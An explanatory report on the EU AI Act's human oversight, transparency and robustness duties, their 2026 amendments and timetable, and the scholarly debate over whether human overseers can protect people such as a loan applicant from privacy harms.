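# Human oversight, transparency and robustness duties in AI regulation: their aims and their effect on privacy harms

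## The three duties, who bears them and when they apply

AI laws place duties of human oversight, transparency and robustness on the organisations that build and use AI systems. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 contains all three, while US state and city laws concentrate on oversight and transparency. Legislators adopted these duties to protect the interests, including privacy, of the people whom AI systems rate, sort or identify.

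Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application because a scoring program has rated her as likely to default. Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system, with the ability and authority to disregard, override or stop it. With oversight, a member of the bank's staff could read her file and overturn the score before the bank refused her. A transparency duty requires disclosure of something about a system to a named audience. She would be told that a program had rated her and given some account of the reasons. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly despite errors, faults, changed conditions or deliberate attack. A robust program would not produce a nonsensical score because a clerk mistyped one field, and an outsider could not extract her bank records by probing it.

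She does not have a right to all of this, though. *Article 14*, the AI Act's oversight rule as annotated on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the power to override an output to the people who carry out the oversight, and nothing in it lets the applicant demand that they use it. Her right to human intervention comes from a narrower law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, she can obtain this intervention from the lender whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. It includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, according to the wording on the legal website Lawplayer. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023), so in December 2026 the right is only weeks old. In any given country, it depends on the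 national law that puts the directive into effect.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under *Article 3* (European Commission online edition), a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the loan case, the software company that sells the scoring program is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that writes its own program and puts it into service under its own name is both. US state laws use the term "developer" where the EU uses "provider".

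The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems, including its main oversight and robustness duties, cover only high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, or because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The list also includes credit assessment, so the bank's program is high-risk.

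An overseer helps the applicant only if the overseer is willing to disagree with the program. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told Andrews that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Walter also pointed to the opposite error, distrusting a system whose decision was sound.

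### AI law and data protection law

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The AI Act takes this definition from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which dates from 2016. The applicant's salary and score are both personal data. A privacy harm is an injury from the collection, inference, exposure or use of information about a person, whether or not anyone discloses a record. If the program infers a chronic illness from her pharmacy payments and lowers her score, she has suffered a privacy harm even though the bank has disclosed no records.

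AI law regulates how a provider designs, tests and documents a system and how a deployer runs it. Data protection law regulates the use of personal data, and it would apply to the bank equally if a clerk did the scoring on a spreadsheet. The Consumer Credit Directive contains a rule of this second kind, which restricts what goes into the scoring program but not the program's design. According to the Parliament's summary, a lender must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks do not count as an external source.

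The AI Act's drafters deliberately kept the two bodies of law apart and explained why in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the binding articles. In the European Commission's edition, *Recital 10* states that the Act does not seek to affect existing law on personal data or the powers of the authorities that supervise it. *Recital 63*, in the same edition, adds that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other rules. A provider could therefore meet every duty in the AI Act while the bank broke the GDPR by feeding the program data it had no right to use.

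One exception allows more use of sensitive data. A provider checking whether its scoring program marks down an ethnic minority may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR places among its specially protected categories. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, extended the permission to deployers and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk category. An organisation may use the permission only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must also control access, use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Even with these conditions, a measure against discrimination can increase the amount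 of sensitive data that a bank or its supplier holds.

### Where the three duties came from

The GDPR contained an early version of the oversight duty. Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, pointed out to Andrews that it already required "meaningful" human intervention in automated decision-making. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, recognised human oversight in its AI Principles, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

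Those guidelines brought the three duties together. *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists their seven non-binding principles, which include human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency. Robustness here covers resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use. Transparency covers traceability, explainability, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what their rights are. The Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, and the AI Act followed in 2024. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly confined themselves to ethics guidelines and recommendations.

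The experts listed "privacy and data governance" as a separate principle alongside the other three, and did not present oversight, transparency or robustness as a means to privacy. The Act follows a similar pattern. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is only one of those rights. When the European Union's legislators restated in 2026 which risks the high-risk rules address, they named bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The list is open-ended and some of its items plainly bear on privacy, but it does not include privacy itself. Judging whether the duties protect privacy therefore requires evidence beyond their stated purpose.

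### The timetable in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. The table lists the Act's main dates and those of two other laws that matter to the loan applicant or to someone like her in the United States.

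| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: definitions, prohibited practices, staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 20 November 2026 | Consumer Credit Directive: human intervention in automated credit assessment |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: machine-readable marking of synthetic content, for generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
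| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's new law on automated decisions, unless a legal challenge delays it |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for Annex III uses such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties were postponed. Those for Annex III uses were originally due on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the high-risk rules, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Such standards are voluntary, but the Commission considers them decisive for legal certainty, because companies use them to work out how to comply and authorities use them to decide what to check. National governments were also late. By summer 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*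 (2026) appeared, only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their point of contact for the Act. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III uses.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concluded that the EU had only gained time. The Future of Privacy Forum also found the core obligations intact, but did not share Raposo's complaint. Pre-2026 analysis of the oversight and robustness articles therefore remains largely usable. The Commission may still limit some of the requirements for products where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

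The omnibus weakened one duty already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The transparency duties were delayed less. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, label deepfakes and give notice of emotion recognition, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of these duties covers a scoring program that works in the background of a loan decision. Loan applicants in Colorado may get some protection sooner, from a new state law that replaces a 2024 AI act and applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. Constangy's *That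 was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the law's focus as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. A pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

When the high-risk rules start to apply to European scoring programs in December 2027, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep an unchanged program indefinitely. Old and new systems will therefore run side by side under different rules for some years. Comparing them will be risky, because providers that redesign their products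 may differ in other ways from those that don't.

### What the available evidence can show

As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties yet, so nobody can observe how those duties work in practice. Anyone assessing them has to use other material.

Legal texts, and lawyers' arguments about them, establish who owes which duties to whom. A close reading can reveal gaps, such as an override power that the applicant cannot invoke. But they do not show whether a bank will comply, or whether compliance would have changed the applicant's result.

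Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can show people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they catch the errors. But the participants may have less training and less to lose than a loan officer, and few do the task daily for months.

Auditors can check records of how people acted under older, narrower laws, such as whether employers published the notices that a hiring rule required. But low compliance with a rule that carries small fines is weak evidence about compliance with a rule that carries large ones, and a published notice does not prove that anyone benefited from it.

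Court judgments and regulators' decisions show how officials apply a duty in cases that affect real people. They arise when somebody notices a problem and has the means to pursue it, so they are a poor guide to how often harm occurs.

In technical tests, researchers attack a model to try to recover information about the people in its training data. Success proves that the model can expose those people under the test conditions. Failure proves much less, because a better attack may succeed later. Neither result shows how many people a leak has actually harmed.

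## The EU duty of human oversight and the argument over whether it can work

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The 2026 omnibus left the wording of this duty unchanged. The article does not define "effectively", and supporters and critics of human oversight disagree mainly about what effective oversight requires and whether overseers can provide it in practice.

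### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The first paragraph of Article 14 governs how AI systems are designed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contract penalties and AI oversight, reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. On that reading, Article 14 alone would let the bank's program refuse loans with no employee watching, as long as one could step in. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions may still prevent this.

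Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, documentation and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a last defence, mostly against failures that engineers could not remove.

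Under the third paragraph of Article 14, when technically feasible, the provider can build an oversight measure into the product, such as a screen that shows the loan officer which facts lowered a score. The provider can also specify a measure for the bank to carry out, such as a second look at every refusal close to the cut-off. The article allows either kind or both, as long as the measures match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

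The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers. The loan officer must be able to:

- understand what the program can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret a score correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a score, or leave the program out of a case altogether;
- halt the program safely with a stop button or something similar.

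The provider has to support these five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue that its product needs less support for some of them. An officer may also have all five and still approve each refusal after a glance.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act's treatment of automation bias because it focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn the loan officer against trusting scores too readily, but the bank decides how many files the officer must clear in an hour.

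Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires someone to examine an individual output before it affects anyone. But EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if applying it there is deemed disproportionate. The check may therefore be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest. It also does not protect people whom the system identifies correctly, even if the identification itself invades their privacy.

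Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's original proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in a non-binding recital, and legislators later moved them into the binding text. Neither article sets a qualification, a maximum caseload or a minimum time for each review.

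### Aims in the text and aims that commentators add

Article 14 names only the reduction of risk as an aim, but people who write about oversight often expect more from it.

Of the expectations placed on overseers, catching errors is the closest to the text of the EU duty, which requires that they be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in much the same way in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

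Dignity fits Article 14 less directly. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policymakers often invoke human rights and dignity when they call for a human in the decision. They worry that a program applies fixed rules and cannot respond to a person's circumstances. Article 14 does not mention dignity, but it can cover dignity indirectly because it mentions fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity. Even then, the article treats a threat to dignity only as a risk to reduce.

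Some commentators also use oversight to determine who is responsible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 14 as requiring that ultimate responsibility remain with human operators. Article 14 contains no such requirement. It assigns tasks and abilities but does not specify who should answer for a wrong decision.

A fourth aim is to make decisions legitimate. Green explains that courts, welfare offices and similar bodies get part of their authority from their expertise and their freedom to adapt a policy to each case. Keeping an official in charge seems to preserve that authority when a program does much of the work. This aim is also missing from Article 14, and it is less relevant to a private bank.

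These aims can conflict. A loan officer who listens patiently to an applicant and then confirms a mistaken score may respect her dignity but does not reduce the risk to her. An officer who takes the blame for the score gives the public somebody to hold responsible without improving later scores.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

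Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most controversial tools, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare offices. An agency can also escape such a restriction by adding an employee who approves every recommendation the program produces.

Discretion gives officials real power to disagree, but Green cites research in which people accept bad advice from machines and reject good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

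The documents that call for meaningful input state that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that most high-stakes settings already allow disagreement, that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists after training. The three expectations closely resemble the abilities in Article 14, so these objections also apply to the final AI Act, although Green was writing about the Commission's proposal.

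Green thinks the difficulty is inherent in overseeing an algorithm. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided.

Green also argues that if overseers cannot catch failures, requiring them does harm, because it reassures people about systems that nobody has fixed. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is pointless if it may not change any. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026)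 make a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it.

The rule also shifts blame to the people who operate a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Police leaders and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, but the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

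Green's last point is the most relevant to privacy. Even if human overseers corrected every false match, a facial recognition network would still expand surveillance. Critics would find it harder to argue against the network, because its operators could point to a safeguard that worked.

Researchers can test the first half of this argument by measuring how well people oversee machines. The claim about legitimacy has weaker support. In *Loomis* and Detroit, courts and officials used human judgment as a defence, but neither example shows that anyone would have abandoned the tools without it. The AI Act also requires accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider cannot offer human oversight in place of a sound product. Green acknowledged that the proposal contained such requirements, but objected that neither it nor any other policy required anyone to test, before adoption, whether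 people could work with the algorithm.

Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the public agency, which would first have to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use for high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, would be prohibited whatever the safeguards. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, but it could not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a great deal. In cases between these extremes, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

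The agency would also have to show that its planned oversight works, first in laboratory studies with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after adoption. It would have to publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to seek the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of this democratic approval, though a regulator could still require it to show that its oversight works.

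### Conditions under which oversight might work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, regard the research on overseers as mixed and think it too early to dismiss oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. They propose four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can actually change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition.
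- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. If the bank gave its loan officer thirty seconds per file and no information about the program, the officer lacked epistemic access and should not be held morally responsible for a bad refusal. Courts may reach a different conclusion, and Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a legal one.

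Their comparison with the AI Act reveals two gaps. First, Article 14 covers power, knowledge and self-control but barely addresses fitting intentions. For example, a recruiter who must both hire the strongest candidates and watch for unfairness may neglect the second task when it seems to interfere with the first. Second, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input, which Sterz and colleagues think may be just as important. Input may matter more for privacy, because an officer who sees only the final score cannot notice that the bank's program has inferred an illness from pharmacy payments.

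A bank can use the four conditions to decide what to provide, but they cannot show whether ordinary staff with ordinary workloads will meet them. Sterz and colleagues call for empirical studies to find out.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts much of Green's pessimism and builds on it. Democracies guard against incompetent or dishonest officeholders by holding elections, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions. Laux argues for the same "institutionalised distrust" towards overseers, who may lack the skill for the task or have reasons to neglect it. Institutions would have to justify their oversight arrangements, auditors would rotate to avoid depending on one client, groups would make some decisions, and affected people could challenge the results. The two-person check on biometric matches fits this approach because it guards against a single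 careless or compromised reviewer.

Some of these safeguards conflict, because rotating auditors have less time to learn how a system works. Laux also sees a limit to Green's demand for proof. Deaths and injuries give a clear benchmark for safety, but people disagree about what counts as adequate protection of a fundamental right. An agency that wanted to prove that its overseers protect privacy would first have to decide what they should prevent.

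### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

Much of Green's evidence comes from judges, police officers and others who make decisions with a machine's help. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that making a decision and overseeing it are separate roles. If the bank's program cannot issue a refusal until a loan officer signs it, the officer is part of the decision, even if they sign without reading. A supervisor who can stop or change refusals that go out automatically is instead correcting a process that would otherwise run without human help. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone in this corrective position who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. In their view, a capable supervisor may protect applicants better than an officer who has to approve every file.

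They also distinguish corrections by when they happen. A supervisor who intervenes before a refusal takes effect can help the applicant herself, while one who reads the logs each week can only improve later decisions. A third option is to set limits in advance, for instance by barring the program from refusing anyone whose file is incomplete.

Baum and Laux's distinction weakens the simple inference that people who make bad decisions will also be bad overseers. But it fits Article 14 imperfectly, and they do not present it as an interpretation of the Act's terms. The article expressly includes systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. It also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so by Baum and Laux's definition the two reviewers are part of the decision. In a small lender, one officer may have to both make decisions and oversee the program. Baum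 and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely.

They recommend adding independent reviewers at a higher level, an idea that Gaube and colleagues develop in detail. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient, a system designer might watch for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the retraining of the model. But people outside the decision may not do better. Baum and Laux concede that staying vigilant can be harder for overseers because they lack the engagement that comes from taking part.

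AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the problem worse because they can act faster than anyone can check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people set limits for agents in advance, and matches this approach to the five abilities in Article 14. The proposal leaves some doubt about who would be responsible, since Article 14 binds providers and Article 26 makes deployers assign the overseers. The paper argues that if monitoring an agent as it works is not effective enough, providers would have to design agents so that people can set such limits.

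### Checklists or tests

Once the high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers will need to show that their oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs and override the ones they should.

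Checklists require few resources, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss the system's errors. Tests measure what overseers do, but they require specialists to design and interpret them, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled whether a bank would need a new test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. They add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always defend its choice afterwards as the best available.

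Neither method works well when people disagree about the right answer. A tester can plant a wrong income figure in a loan file and see whether the officer finds it. Planting an unfair decision is harder, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all.

Much of the practical guidance from researchers resembles a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* recommends confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. It also asks assessors to find out, possibly through a test, whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for hiring systems, but leave its empirical evaluation to future work.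 They also identify an obstacle to both methods, which is that a provider that builds its hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs as evidence. The employer that uses the tool may then struggle to oversee it.

The Act does not clearly choose between the methods. Laux thought that reading a duty to test overseers into the Commission's proposal would stretch it too far. Sterz and colleagues, however, treat the word "effectively" as a minimum threshold that courts will have to apply case by case. A provider with a complete checklist might therefore still lose a lawsuit if its overseers plainly never caught anything.

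### Draft standards and official guidance

European standards bodies are trying to turn Article 14 into more specific requirements. They first grouped human oversight with logging and transparency in a general standard on trustworthy AI, which Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), lists among its projects. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records the approval of a separate part as a new project on 11 March 2026. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

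The table lists the five abilities in Article 14 alongside the conditions Sterz and colleagues associate with them and the most closely related clauses in the draft DIN published.

| Ability under Article 14 | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Related clauses in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Continuous monitoring; training material |
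| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Interpret the output | Epistemic access | Support for interpreting outputs; training material |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power and self-control | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control | Transition to a safe state |

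The clause on testing goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. The final standard will meet part of Green's demand for evidence if it requires providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, but it will add little to a checklist if providers can just test whether overseers can define automation bias.

Other clauses in the draft address problems that critics have raised, including overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and systems that act too fast for real-time intervention. The draft also limits the residual risk where oversight depends on measures the deployer carries out. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical barriers against unreviewed matches and the competence and independence of reviewers.

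Official explanations of Article 14 offer less detail. The European Commission's online edition of the Act includes a short summary that mostly restates the article and has no legal force. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, reached the draft stage in November 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the Act's dependence on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors. Courts will keep some of that power because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, following a standard only creates a presumption that a provider has complied. In a dispute, judges would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective, and they could find that the standard itself required too little.

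## The EU duties of transparency, accuracy and robustness

A loan officer cannot oversee a scoring program without knowing what it measures and how often it is wrong, and even an attentive officer cannot keep up with a program that fails constantly. Human oversight therefore depends on two other duties in the AI Act. Article 13 requires the provider to explain a high-risk system to the deployer, and Article 15 requires the provider to make the system accurate, robust and secure. Other articles require disclosures to workers, applicants, internet users, regulators and the public.

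The European Union left most of these rules unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. Articles 13, 15, 26, 53 and 86 kept their wording. Legislators changed the procedure for codes of practice under Article 50, shortened one type of entry in the public database and added to the Act a second way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The high-risk duties apply to credit and hiring only from December 2027, but most of Article 50 already applies.

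### Who learns what, and when

The table sorts the transparency duties by audience.

| Rule | Who informs whom | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | On supplying the system | Choose, run and oversee the system |
| Article 26(7) | Employer informs workers and their representatives | Before using a high-risk system at work | Use any consultation rights in national labour law |
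| Article 26(11) | Deployer informs people subject to an Annex III system that makes or supports decisions | No set moment | Ask for an explanation or complain |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs a person whom a decision has harmed | After the decision, on request | Challenge the decision under other laws |
| Article 50(1) | Provider informs people who interact with its system | By the first interaction | Decide how far to trust it and what to reveal |
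| Article 50(2) | Provider informs anyone who checks a piece of content | When they check | Find out whether AI produced it |
| Article 50(3) | Deployer informs people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | By the first exposure | Leave, if they can, or use data protection rights |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer informs the audience of deepfakes and some texts | By the first exposure | Judge the content with more caution |
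| Articles 49 and 71 | Providers and public-sector deployers inform the public | Before marketing or use | Find out which systems exist |
| Article 53 | Model provider informs authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | On request for authorities; otherwise as a standing duty | Supervise the model, build on it or examine its sources |

Only Articles 26(11) and 86 would tell the loan applicant anything about her own case.

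### Instructions for deployers

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear and complete instructions. For a program that a bank uses to score applicants, the instructions would state its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger applicants' rights. They would also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the program needs and, where relevant, how the bank can collect and read its logs.

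Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider has to report how the program performs for particular groups of people, and describe the data it uses, only "when appropriate". It has to describe the program's capacity to explain its scores only "where applicable". A bank that doesn't receive this last description may struggle to tell an applicant why it refused her.

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions when using the program, to monitor it, and, if it presents a risk, to suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. If the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risky data processing, the bank must use the Article 13 information to write it. A privacy officer who reads in that information that the program uses pharmacy payments could object before the bank scores anyone.

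Providers often depend on other companies for the information they can give a bank, and Punzi and colleagues identified the same obstacle for hiring tools. The European Union has tightened its rules on sharing this information. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Suppliers of models and components must agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. But an original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

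### Notice and explanation for the people affected

An employer that wants to use an AI system to allocate tasks according to workers' past behaviour would first need to inform the workers and their representatives. A works council might respond by demanding negotiations, but any right to negotiate would come from national labour law, because Article 26(7) only requires the employer to inform people.

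Article 26(11) applies when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about a person. The bank would have to tell the applicant that she is subject to such a system. The binding text sets no deadline and requires no further detail. Recital 93 suggests that deployers also describe the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

That right, in Article 86, arises once the bank has decided. The applicant can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the program's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the bank could not avoid giving an explanation by having an officer sign the refusal.

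An explanation may expose a privacy harm. If the program inferred an illness from pharmacy payments and refused the loan largely for that reason, a proper explanation would reveal the inference. But if the inference had little influence on the result, the bank could leave it out of the explanation while still holding the information.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles the loan applicant to an explanation, so Article 86 may add little for her. It could matter more to rejected job applicants, because no comparable directive covers hiring.

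The gap is larger for older systems. The European Union's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers. On that wording, a private bank that keeps using a program unchanged would not owe applicants the notice or the explanation. The exemption also removes most of Article 86's practical effect until December 2027, although the omnibus did not postpone that article.

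### Chatbots, agents and emotion recognition

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain the most detailed official reading of Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines become applicable only when the Commission formally adopts them in all language versions.

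Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange sufficient in most cases. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant" or announcing that a website's services use AI. Providers will probably have to repeat the notice where users are vulnerable, easily misled or likely to become attached, for example when they use AI for health or financial advice or as a companion.

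A provider can omit the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. It would cover coding assistants available only to professional developers, but not helpdesk chatbots that users might mistake for people. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs the notice.

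According to the European Commission, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) mentions only the first requirement, so a provider might dispute the second. Naming the user shows other people whom to hold responsible, but it also reveals the user's identity to strangers.

Someone who knows that a chatbot is artificial may confide in it less, or more. The notice disclosing that it is artificial need not explain what the company will do with the conversation. Data protection law governs that explanation, which the Commission treats as a separate duty with a different aim.

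Article 50(3) has the closest connection to privacy. It covers emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice, and biometric categorisation, which uses such data to sort people by characteristics like age or gender. It does not cover a program that guesses someone's mood only from the words of an email. The European Commission traces the duty to a recital that describes these systems as potentially intrusive to people's privacy.

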